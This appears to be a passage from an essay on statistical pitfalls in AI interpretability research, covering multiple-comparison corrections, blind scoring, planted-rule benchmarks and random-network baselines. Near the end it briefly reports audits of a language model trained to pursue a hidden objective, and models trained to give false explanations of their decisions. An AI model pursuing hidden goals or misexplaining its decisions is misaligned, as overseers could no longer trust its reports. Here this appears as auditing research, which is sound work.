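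Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an analyst has 10 concepts in mind, such as anger, French and legal language. For every latent and every concept, the analyst tests whether the latent is more active on texts with the concept than on texts without it. That makes 163,840 tests. If no latent has anything to do with any of the concepts, the number that reach p = 0.001 is still about

163,840 × 0.001 ≈ 164

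or roughly 16 latents for each concept. Each would have a p-value that looks respectable in a paper, and the analyst could probably think of a label for it.

The same calculation helps interpret a real result. If 180 tests pass, chance explains nearly all of them. If 500 pass, up to a third are probably false positives, but the analyst can't tell which.

### Two error rates and how to control them

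Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. They usually control one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in the whole set of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no findings.

The Bonferroni procedure controls the family-wise error rate:

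1. Count the tests, m.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 0.05.
3. Accept only results with a p-value of 0.05/m or less.

For the SAE, the threshold is 0.05/163,840, or about 3 in 10 million. The procedure works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

This threshold requires less extra data than you might expect. A result needs to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero to reach p = 0.001 and about 5.1 to reach 3 in 10 million. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, an effect that just reaches the first threshold with 1,000 texts would typically reach the second with about 2,400.

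Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced a less strict procedure for the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate, q.
3. Give the i-th p-value in the list a limit of q × i/m.
4. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Accept it and every smaller one.

Their example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. With both error rates set at 0.05, the first five p-values are:

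| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

The other ten all exceed their limits. Bonferroni accepts three results, and the newer procedure also accepts a fourth, the reduction in deaths, which is presumably what patients care about most.

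The limits are looser further down the list because a few errors matter less among many findings. If 2,000 of the SAE tests reached p = 0.0006, chance would account for at most about 98 of them, which is under 5 per cent. The analyst could then accept all 2,000, at a threshold about 2,000 times looser than Bonferroni's.

Whether to control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on the claim. Someone who announces that a model has a latent for deception should control the family-wise rate, because the claim is wrong if that one finding is false. For a list of candidates to study further, the false discovery rate makes more sense. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend it for screening, where too many false leads would burden the later confirmatory work.

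### When the tests are correlated

Many latents are active on the same texts, so their tests are not independent. This makes false positives come in clumps, though their expected number stays the same. As an extreme case, suppose the 163,840 tests consisted of about 1,638 groups of 100, and all the tests in a group always gave the same result. The average number of false positives at p = 0.001 would still be 164, but about one search in five would produce none, and each of the others would produce at least a hundred. A hundred latents that all seem to track legal language could therefore be the result of a single coincidence.

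Bonferroni's guarantee still holds in this case, but the threshold is about 100 times stricter than it needs to be. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also remains valid under a certain kind of positive dependence. But the false discovery rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) warns that when tests are correlated, an analyst may often make no discoveries and at other times report a list with a far higher proportion of false ones than the stated rate.

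Another option is to shuffle the labels among the texts, repeat the search and record the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst accepts only results that beat 95 per cent of those best scores. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between latents, so the threshold accounts for them. Each repeat has to include every step the analyst took to find the result, including any choice of layer.

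### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Brain imaging has the same problem, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) illustrated in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Then they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, separately for each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume).

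The researchers tested 8,064 voxels. At p < 0.001, 16 voxels in groups of at least three neighbours were "active", including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. None remained after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, whether they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or a method that controls the family-wise error rate, even when they raised the permitted error rate to 0.25.

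False positives would tend to come in clumps here too, because the processing had smoothed the images, which blends each voxel with its neighbours. That could explain why there were 16 voxels when chance would give about 8.

In the full article, which has the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues also checked how often other researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 74 per cent of the relevant 2008 studies had done so, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had. Many of the rest relied on a strict-looking threshold such as p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size. Those cutoffs stay the same whether a study tests 15,000 or 45,000 voxels, so they can't be right for both. Some researchers chose which comparisons to correct depending on how the results came out.

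The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about correction in brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the study.

### The Bible code

The salmon's false positives were easy to correct because everybody knew how many voxels there were, but it's much harder to correct for choices that nobody wrote down.

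In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (1994), Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg treated the Hebrew text as a single string of letters and looked for words spelled out at equal intervals, such as every 50th letter. Such words are common in any long text. The word "Torah" appears this way 56,769 times in Genesis, according to *The Torah Codes* by Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay. The 1994 paper went further, claiming that the names of famous rabbis who lived long after Genesis was written appeared unusually close to the rabbis' dates of birth or death.

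The study looked careful. The researchers had drawn up a second list of 32 rabbis at the request of the statistician Persi Diaconis, choosing them by the length of their encyclopedia entries. They compared the true pairing of names and dates with 999,999 random pairings, using four measures of closeness. On the best measure, the true pairing had a p-value of about 4 in a million. They then applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying this by four because they had used four measures, and got about 1 in 60,000.

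But the correction covered only the four measures. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) examined the other choices behind the result. The rabbis had many names, nicknames and acronyms, often with several spellings, and the list used fewer than half of them. There are at least eight ways to write a Hebrew date, and the list used three. Each of the three, tested separately, did very well on at least one of the two lists of rabbis. The best p-value among the other five was 0.046.

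To test whether this freedom was enough to produce the effect, the critics made their own list of names. They kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29, and justified each change. Their list produced a one-in-a-million result in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and nothing interesting in Genesis. A biblical scholar who compared the lists saw no essential difference in quality.

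This is less surprising once the possible choices are counted. Sixteen yes-or-no choices give 65,536 versions of an analysis. If the versions gave independent results, the best would typically have a p-value of around 1 in 65,000. Real versions overlap a great deal, so it would take more than sixteen choices, but a list of 102 names allows many more. The result was also fragile. Removing one particular name made it about ten times weaker, and removing four of the 32 rabbis changed it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

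The *War and Peace* list shows that choosing names could have produced the Genesis result, but not that anyone did this. To look for evidence that someone had, McKay and colleagues changed many other details of the original study one at a time. If the original choices had been arbitrary, roughly half of the changes should have made the result stronger, but only a small fraction did. This doesn't mean that anyone had tried all those alternatives, because names that happen to suit one measure of distance tend to do worse on another.

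The critics also asked a historian to list names for the same 32 rabbis without consulting the original list. The result was 0.233 for those rabbis and 0.404 for 26 others. Witztum objected that the *War and Peace* list broke the rules behind the original one. The critics replied that most of those rules first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the lists. I find the historian's results the most convincing part of the reply, because they don't depend on which side had the better rules.

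### Undeclared choices in network research

An analyst of neural networks has at least as much freedom as someone choosing names for rabbis. With 12 layers, three ways of averaging over tokens, four SAE sizes and five reasonable sets of example texts, there are 720 versions of the search described above. Together they make about 118 million tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 4 in 10 billion.

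The problem can arise even if the analyst runs only a few of those versions. Someone who finds nothing at layer 3 and then finds a pattern at layer 6 has run two searches, but would have gone on to layer 9 if layer 6 had also shown nothing. The count should include the searches they would have run. Those are hard to list afterwards, so it's easier to arrange the work so that the count no longer matters.

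### Separate data for finding and for testing

The simplest remedy is to split the texts in two before looking at them. The analyst searches the first half freely, across any number of layers and SAEs, and keeps the best latent for each of the 10 concepts. The analyst then runs only 10 tests on the second half, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10, or 0.005, no matter how many latents the first search covered.

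Before opening the second half, the analyst writes down the claim, such as "Latent 4,071 at layer 6 is more active, on average, on negative reviews than on positive ones, with p below 0.005." The note should also specify how to average over tokens and which reviews to leave out, because making those choices after seeing the data could amount to another search.

The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the effect's size. The top result of a large search usually scores high partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new texts. But the halves have to be separate. If they contain reviews of the same films, or different sentences from the same review, the same fluke can appear in both. And if a claim fails on the second half and the analyst adjusts it and tests it there again, the second half has become part of the search.

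### Thresholds fixed in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The network reads strings of brackets and keeps track of how deeply they are nested and whether they match. McCann wrote an explanation of how it does this and tested the explanation first on the network it came from, then on four others trained from different random starting weights:

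| What the test compares | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (average gap) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest average squared gap) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of overwriting a part | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of removing a part | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

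The first result, 0.000174, missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. Without a threshold, McCann could have called it a very good fit. Instead, the paper reports a near-miss and attributes most of the gap to the network's uncertainty about nesting depth.

The other three passes on the original network mean very little, as McCann says. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so the gap between the two sets of weights had to be zero. For the correlations, McCann originally planned to predict the effects with a quick approximation, but the correlations between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with a more exact method whose predictions must equal the measurements, apart from small numerical errors, so the explanation could no longer fail a test it had been failing. The analyst therefore has to fix the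 measurement in advance as well as the threshold, and check that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

The failures on the other networks were more useful, because they led McCann to propose that separately trained networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann then tried this idea on nine language models from the Pythia-70m family.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Corrections and fresh data both guard against luck, but they don't remove latents that pass only because they are correlated with a useful one. If one latent tracks negative reviews, any latent that tends to be active alongside it will pass too, on new texts as well as old. Model-X knockoffs, a method from Candès and colleagues, instead tests whether a latent helps to predict the label when all the other latents are known.

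The analyst makes a fake copy, or *knockoff*, of every latent, without looking at the labels. Swapping any latents with their copies must leave the overall statistical pattern unchanged. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.6. The copy of the first must also have a correlation of 0.6 with the second latent and with the second latent's copy. Its correlation with its own original can be as low as 0.2 if both latents are treated alike. The lower this correlation is, the easier it is to tell a useful latent from its copy.

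Next, the analyst trains one model to predict the label from the originals and copies together, and calculates for each latent

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is interchangeable with its copy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. For a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the analyst finds the smallest threshold t for which

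(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and selects the latents with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This step ignored the labels, so it didn't create extra opportunities for chance matches with them. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and one more latent would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

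The 10 per cent figure may not hold, because the guarantee requires the analyst to know how the latents are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximated them with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. SAE latents are usually zero on most inputs. One of the top ten selected latents was active on only 5 per cent of inputs, while a Gaussian copy is practically never exactly zero, so the original and the copy are easy to tell apart, which the method is supposed to prevent. Candès and colleagues found in early experiments that knockoffs tolerate some error in the distribution, but that doesn't establish that they tolerate this one.

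Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 per cent of the latents carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow. A latent can miss the threshold because its effect is weak, or because another latent carries the same information. The 129 selected latents are associated with sentiment, but the method doesn't test whether the network uses them. Researchers also dispute whether SAE latents are meaningful units at all.

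### Exploration needs its own label

Many researchers would object that interpretability is too young for such strict rules. An analyst who had to state every claim first would never have found the network that adds numbers as if moving around a clock face, because nobody would have thought of it. Strict thresholds can also hide real effects. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from brain imaging in which only one region, on the right side of the brain, passed the corrected threshold. A figure showing only that region would suggest that the left side was not involved. Adding the weaker results, faded according to their strength, made the activity look much more symmetrical.

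This is a good argument for exploring freely and publishing weak results, but not for presenting the outcome of a search as a test. Balmer was exploring when he fitted a formula to four hydrogen lines, and he needed no restrictions on how he did it. The test was whether the formula also fit the five further lines. A paper can report an exploratory finding as a candidate, state roughly how many latents, layers and concepts were searched, list the failures, and make no claim yet about the p-value.

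Testing the candidate is usually easier in a network than in a brain, because the analyst can run the model on another thousand texts the same afternoon. Rare behaviour is the exception. If a model has done something alarming in only 30 known conversations, splitting them evenly leaves 15 for the search and 15 for the test, which may be too few for either. It may then be better to use all 30 for the search and call the result a candidate until more cases turn up.

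## Keep the analyst from seeing what is expected

Counting tests and splitting the data protect an analyst from mistaking chance for a real pattern. But many findings also depend on someone judging that ten sentences share a theme, or that the dots on a plot form a circle, and that person usually knows which answer would make the better paper. Two cases from around 1900 show how badly experienced observers can go wrong.

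### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli saw a network of fine straight lines on Mars, which became known as canals. According to the Edinburgh Review, nobody else saw them for some years, then other observers gradually confirmed them. The American astronomer Percival Lowell recorded many more. Working independently, people who studied the drawings by Lowell's team arrived at much the same maps, and the reviewer found it "almost impossible to believe" that the maps were wrong.

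*Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (Evans and Maunder, June 1903) reports a test of whether people would see such lines where there were none. The observers were boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, mostly aged 12 to 14, who knew nothing about Mars or the dispute. About twenty boys at a time sat between 15 and 62 feet from a disc a few inches wide and copied it into a blank circle. Evans and Maunder told them to draw everything they were sure of and gave no hint that there might be lines.

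One disc had no canals on it, only small irregular marks and a few winding ones like rivers. The boys' 55 drawings of it contained 147 canals. Boys at 17 feet drew 3.25 canals each on average, those at 23 to 26 feet drew 4.25, and those at about 37 feet drew only 1.3. At middle distances, the boys saw the marks joined into lines, while from very close they could see the marks as they were, and from far away most saw nothing.

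None of 19 boys drew a canal when the disc showed only the large dark areas of Mars, but 10 of 11 did when the disc included canals. Evans and Maunder also pointed out that a straight line stays visible even when it is much thinner than the smallest visible dot. Real canals would therefore have been easy to see, and astronomers would not have been arguing about them.

The boys expected nothing, so expectation can't be the whole explanation, but it may have added to the effect. Boys who first drew the disc from a good distance and then moved to the back saw more canals there than boys who started at the back. The boys also agreed more about the canals than about the large features that really were on the disc. Agreement is weak evidence when all the observers are prone to the same errors, as people are and as copies of one language model are.

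### N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Hines writes in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that at least 30 papers confirmed the rays in less than a year, while other laboratories found nothing. Most of the evidence was that a faint light, such as a small spark or a spot of luminous paint, seemed to brighten slightly when the rays reached it.

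The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and described the visit in a September 1904 letter to *Nature* that Hines reprints. In one experiment, a prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, kept seeing the same spectrum. Wood also swapped a steel file, a supposed source of the rays, for a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer noticed no difference.

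Before the test with the file, Wood had asked three times whether the prism faced left or right, and the experimenter and the assistant were wrong every time. A blind test can be this short when the effect is claimed to be obvious. Someone who could see the rays and was right 95 per cent of the time would get all three wrong only once in 8,000 attempts, while a guesser would do so once in 8. The result therefore favours guessing by a factor of 1,000.

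The laboratory's photographs were also open to bias, although they look like objective evidence. The experimenter had built up each pair of images from five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand and knowing which image was supposed to be brighter. Holding the plate a fraction of a second longer on one side would have been enough to produce the difference. Wood proposed using two sealed screens that look the same, only one of which blocks the rays. One person changes the screens and keeps a record, while another takes the photographs without knowing which screen is in place. Most of the remedies below are versions of this procedure.

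### Why the strongest examples mislead

A common way to label a neuron or direction is to read the texts that score highest on it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events, and each began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron with confidence.

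An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose BERT gives each sentence only two numbers, and the analyst sorts by the first. On Quora, the highest-scoring cluster is about songs, at (0.9, 0.8). In the novels it is about pockets, at (0.9, −0.8). The clusters differ only in the second number, which the analyst isn't looking at. BERT actually gives each sentence 768 numbers, so sentences that match on one can differ on the other 767. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the far edge of a collection often share a topic. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the topic at the edge differs between collections.

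Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how common this was. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples for a neuron, top examples for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets, 82 per cent of the random-direction sets, and 14 per cent of the sets picked at random. Most of the patterns were really in the sentences, but finding one was no reason to think that a neuron was special. The number of patterns found also varied widely between annotators, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

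Sorting all the sentences gives a better picture. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided them into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within each collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent. So some patterns hold across different kinds of text, but fewer than one in ten of those found in a single collection do.

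With image networks, analysts can also create the strongest example through *feature visualization*, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks that make these visualizations meaningless. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images, and used it to switch a unit between two signals, one for each kind of input. The unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Altering a whole layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

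Nobody would build such a network by accident, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process visualizations largely along different paths than they use for natural images. In both cases, the analyst studies extreme inputs and then draws conclusions about ordinary ones.

### Language models that write and score the labels

Analysts now often have one language model write a latent's label and another score it. In a test called fuzzing, the scorer reads the label and some short texts with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 such tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website about latents. The texts were 17 tokens long, and the latent's strongest activation was nearly always on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle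 token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, because the stored tests don't include them. If the marks on the inactive texts were placed at random, the rule's score drops to 0.880. But another rule only counts the marks, so it scores 0.969 wherever they are.

The language models probably weren't using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a score of 0.838 can't be good evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label scores higher.

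Chen cut new texts at random places and asked a commercial model, Jev, to predict how active each latent would be on each token. With the correct labels, the predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. With the labels shuffled among the latents, the correlation was 0.013, so false labels had almost no predictive value in this test.

People may be less careful than language models. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a test in which people judged how large the error was in individual predictions, with or without a written explanation. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 per cent with the real one and 45.8 per cent with one written for a different case. These differences are well within chance. Confidence rose slightly with both kinds of explanation, although the evidence was borderline for the mismatched ones (p = 0.051). The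 task differs from labelling latents, so the result doesn't settle whether people or language models are easier to fool.

A label from an unrelated latent is also easy to reject as a fake. Labels that are too broad are harder to reject, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that language models tend to write these when they get only one attempt. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and those 100 are all complaints about endings. Its label is "film reviews", which fits 2,000 texts, including those 100. The test uses ten of the texts that activate the latent most strongly and ten random ones. The label fits all of the first ten, and very few random texts are film reviews, so it gets about 99 per cent of the answers right even though the latent is active on only 5 per cent of film reviews.

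*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes checking scoring methods for this by adding wrong cases to a label and seeing whether the score falls. A common score, the correlation on a mixture of top and random examples, failed the check, but the F1 score passed. F1 combines the share of active texts that the label covers with the share of the label's texts that are active. For "film reviews" it would be about 0.10.

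A language model can also bring expectations to an analysis, because its training data may include the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain circuits that researchers had already published. One circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Without running any experiments, Claude could list this circuit's attention heads and what each was supposed to do. Claude did not say during its analyses that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, but one described a "name mover" pattern, a phrase from that paper.

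Haklay and colleagues then mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's accuracy barely fell until more than 70 per cent of the mixture was noise, then dropped sharply. Claude might have stayed accurate up to that point by relying on memory, or because the real results were still recognizable. The sharp drop shows that memory can't fully explain its accuracy.

The published answers weren't always right either. Researchers had described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent.

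### Hide the real plot among 19 fakes

Statisticians have a simple way to test whether a pattern in a plot is more than imagination. Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed it in 2009, and Hadley Wickham and colleagues developed it further the next year. It works like a police lineup:

1. Make 19 plots from a null model, for example by shuffling the labels among the texts.
2. Put the real plot among them in a random position.
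3. Ask someone who has never seen the real plot which of the 20 looks most different.

If the real data have no more structure than the null data, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, or 0.05.

Each fake has to go through the whole analysis. In the earlier example of 600 reviews labelled by coin toss, an analyst who fits a new direction to each set of shuffled labels will get 20 plots with perfect separation, and the viewer can only guess which one is real. If the analyst fits the direction once, to the real labels, the real plot will stand out only because the direction was fitted to its labels.

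Several viewers can give stronger evidence. If three viewers choose independently, the probability that at least two pick the real plot by luck is

3 × (1/20)² × (19/20) + (1/20)³ ≈ 0.007

| Viewers | Who pick the real plot | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | at least 2 | 0.023 |
| 10 | at least 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | at least 3 | 0.012 |
| 10 | at least 4 | 0.001 |

Different viewers may notice the same accidental pattern, so their choices aren't independent. In the worst case, ten viewers have identical taste and look at the same 20 plots, one real and 19 fake. They will all pick the same plot, and if the real one has no real structure, they will pick it with probability 1/20, the same as a single viewer. Making 19 new fakes for each viewer reduces this probability. All ten would then pick the real plot only if it was the most striking of 191 plots, which has probability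 1/191. This is much lower than 1/20, but far higher than the (1/20)¹⁰ we would get by treating the viewers as independent.

The test also works for lists of sentences. An analyst could hide a neuron's top ten sentences among 19 lists from random directions and ask which list has the clearest theme. Given the results for BERT, its neurons would probably fail the test.

### Score the labels without knowing where they came from

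When the claim is a label, the analyst can follow a procedure much like the one that Wood proposed for the photographs:

1. Mix the labels with others written in the same way for random directions, and with labels that belong to different latents. A script keeps the record of which is which.
2. For each label, collect texts from the whole range of activation, along with texts on which the latent is inactive. Some of the inactive ones should fit the label, to catch labels that are too broad. Cut the texts at random places.
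3. Ask a scorer, who sees only the label and the texts, to predict where the latent is active.
4. Save all the scores before opening the record, and compare the groups against a threshold fixed in advance.

A latent's pattern is easier to recognise in the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw several texts that activated a latent and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average over 56 latents, but 78 per cent when the activating texts came from the top of the range. A language model's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so it could do much of the judging in this task.

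The analyst should also report the score someone could get without understanding anything. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) tests each label on a shuffled set of 14 texts, ten chosen at random. Most latents are inactive on nearly all texts, so a judge who always answered "inactive" would usually be right about those ten, a score of about 71 per cent.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar control for image networks. In the original test, people study images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images contains the feature. Sometimes one of the new images resembles the weak examples, so people can pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. The control replaces the strong examples with uninformative ones. People should then choose correctly only 50 per cent of the time, and if they don't, the test measures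 something other than understanding.

The question can also reveal the expected answer. *VITAL* (2025) tested visualizations with 58 participants. In one task, they saw a word and rated how well an image matched it. In a harder task, they described the image without being given a word, which is closer to an analyst's real situation.

### Plant an answer and see whether the method finds it

For most networks, nobody knows the right explanation, so even a blind scorer can only check whether a label predicts activations. A researcher can avoid this problem by training a network to follow a chosen rule and giving it to an analyst who doesn't know the rule.

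Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, did this with 720 versions of a small language model. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. A hidden rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation at all. The analyst, itself a language model, saw ten decisions plus the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions. Average accuracy in per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points, was:

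| Given besides the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped a little. The SAE latents and circuit tracing didn't reliably help. The logit lens converts a network's intermediate activations into word predictions. Its scores depended mainly on which piece of information was being scored and hardly at all on whether the rule used it. An analyst could easily have mistaken those scores for a finding about the rule.

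It also matters whether the analyst knows what kind of answer to expect. The hidden rules were all decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. A simple program assumed this and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. Without looking inside the network, it scored 77.1 per cent on the models without explanations, higher than the SAE latents.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. This shows that a blind audit can work, but because the teams could use several methods, their success is weak evidence about the value of SAEs in particular. *Pando* was designed to separate what a tool contributes from what an analyst could learn just by questioning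 the model.

How far these results generalize depends on whether planted rules resemble what networks learn on their own. Zhong and colleagues argue that their models are an easy case, with few inputs and clear rules, so tools that fail on them are unlikely to do well on harder problems. This is plausible but not certain, because they added each rule with a small amount of extra training and used SAEs that other researchers had made for the model before it learned the rule. Those SAEs may have had no latents for the new rule, and might do better on something the model had learned originally.

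A planted answer can also make a method look better than it is. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain 84 planted circuits with an average of about two parts each. The models chose the correct role from five options for 67 to 79 per cent of the parts, while always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44 per cent. To check the scores for the written explanations, two people rated a sample without knowing which model had written each one.

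Khan and colleagues then tested three of the models on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, a much larger language model, uses to add three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had explained the planted circuits best by a small margin, got only one part right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and GPT-5.4 got six. Gemini had often mistaken signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a model that explains planted circuits well may do poorly on a natural one.

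## Compare with a network that never learned

The *Pando* models had a known rule inside them, so a good method should have found something. Testing a method on a network that contains nothing to find is just as useful. If the method finds a sentiment direction in a network with random weights, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that training created it. The random network is a null model, which can't contain the claimed mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible to the network under study. The analyst runs the same analysis on both.

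An analyst needs only a few lines of code to make a copy of a language model with random weights. Neuroscientists have no equivalent, because nobody can build a brain that has normal anatomy but has never learned anything.

### What to randomize

You can build this comparison in several ways, and each tests something different. In this table, an *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token before any layer of the network has processed it.

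| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training contribute anything? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the layers add to what the embeddings already contain? |
| One block random, the rest trained | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Is the finding tied to particular neurons? |
| Labels shuffled among the texts | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
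| Partly trained checkpoint | When during training did the pattern appear? |
| Control task | Could the probe have memorized the answers word by word? |

None of these requires retraining the network, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several take no more compute than running the model over the texts once.

Keeping the trained embeddings in the untrained network makes it a stronger baseline, because training shapes the embeddings too. For example, "dull" and "boring" may already have similar embeddings before the first layer processes them.

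Rotating the activations is very informative for testing claims about single neurons but useless for testing claims about linear probes. Rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if the analyst rotates a probe's weights w along with the activation h, the score w · h stays the same. But suppose that only the first of two neurons responds to anger, with an activation of (3, 0) on angry texts. After a 45-degree rotation, the activation is about (2.1, 2.1), and both neurons respond. If single neurons have clear meanings, analysts should therefore find fewer clear meanings after a rotation. For BERT, the annotators who looked at top sentences found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

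Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe earlier work in which induction heads formed abruptly early in training. These are attention heads that help to continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. A checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) from just before they formed has probably learned a lot about which words are common, but it has no induction heads. If a method finds them in that checkpoint, something is wrong with the method.

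### How many random networks it takes

In the film-review example, a colleague tried one untrained network, which got 78 per cent of the reviews right when the trained one got 82. A single network gives no idea of how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that uses B of them:

1. Choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy on new texts.
2. Make B copies of the network with different random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each.
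3. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 11 of 100 random networks reach 82 per cent, p is 12/101, or about 0.12.

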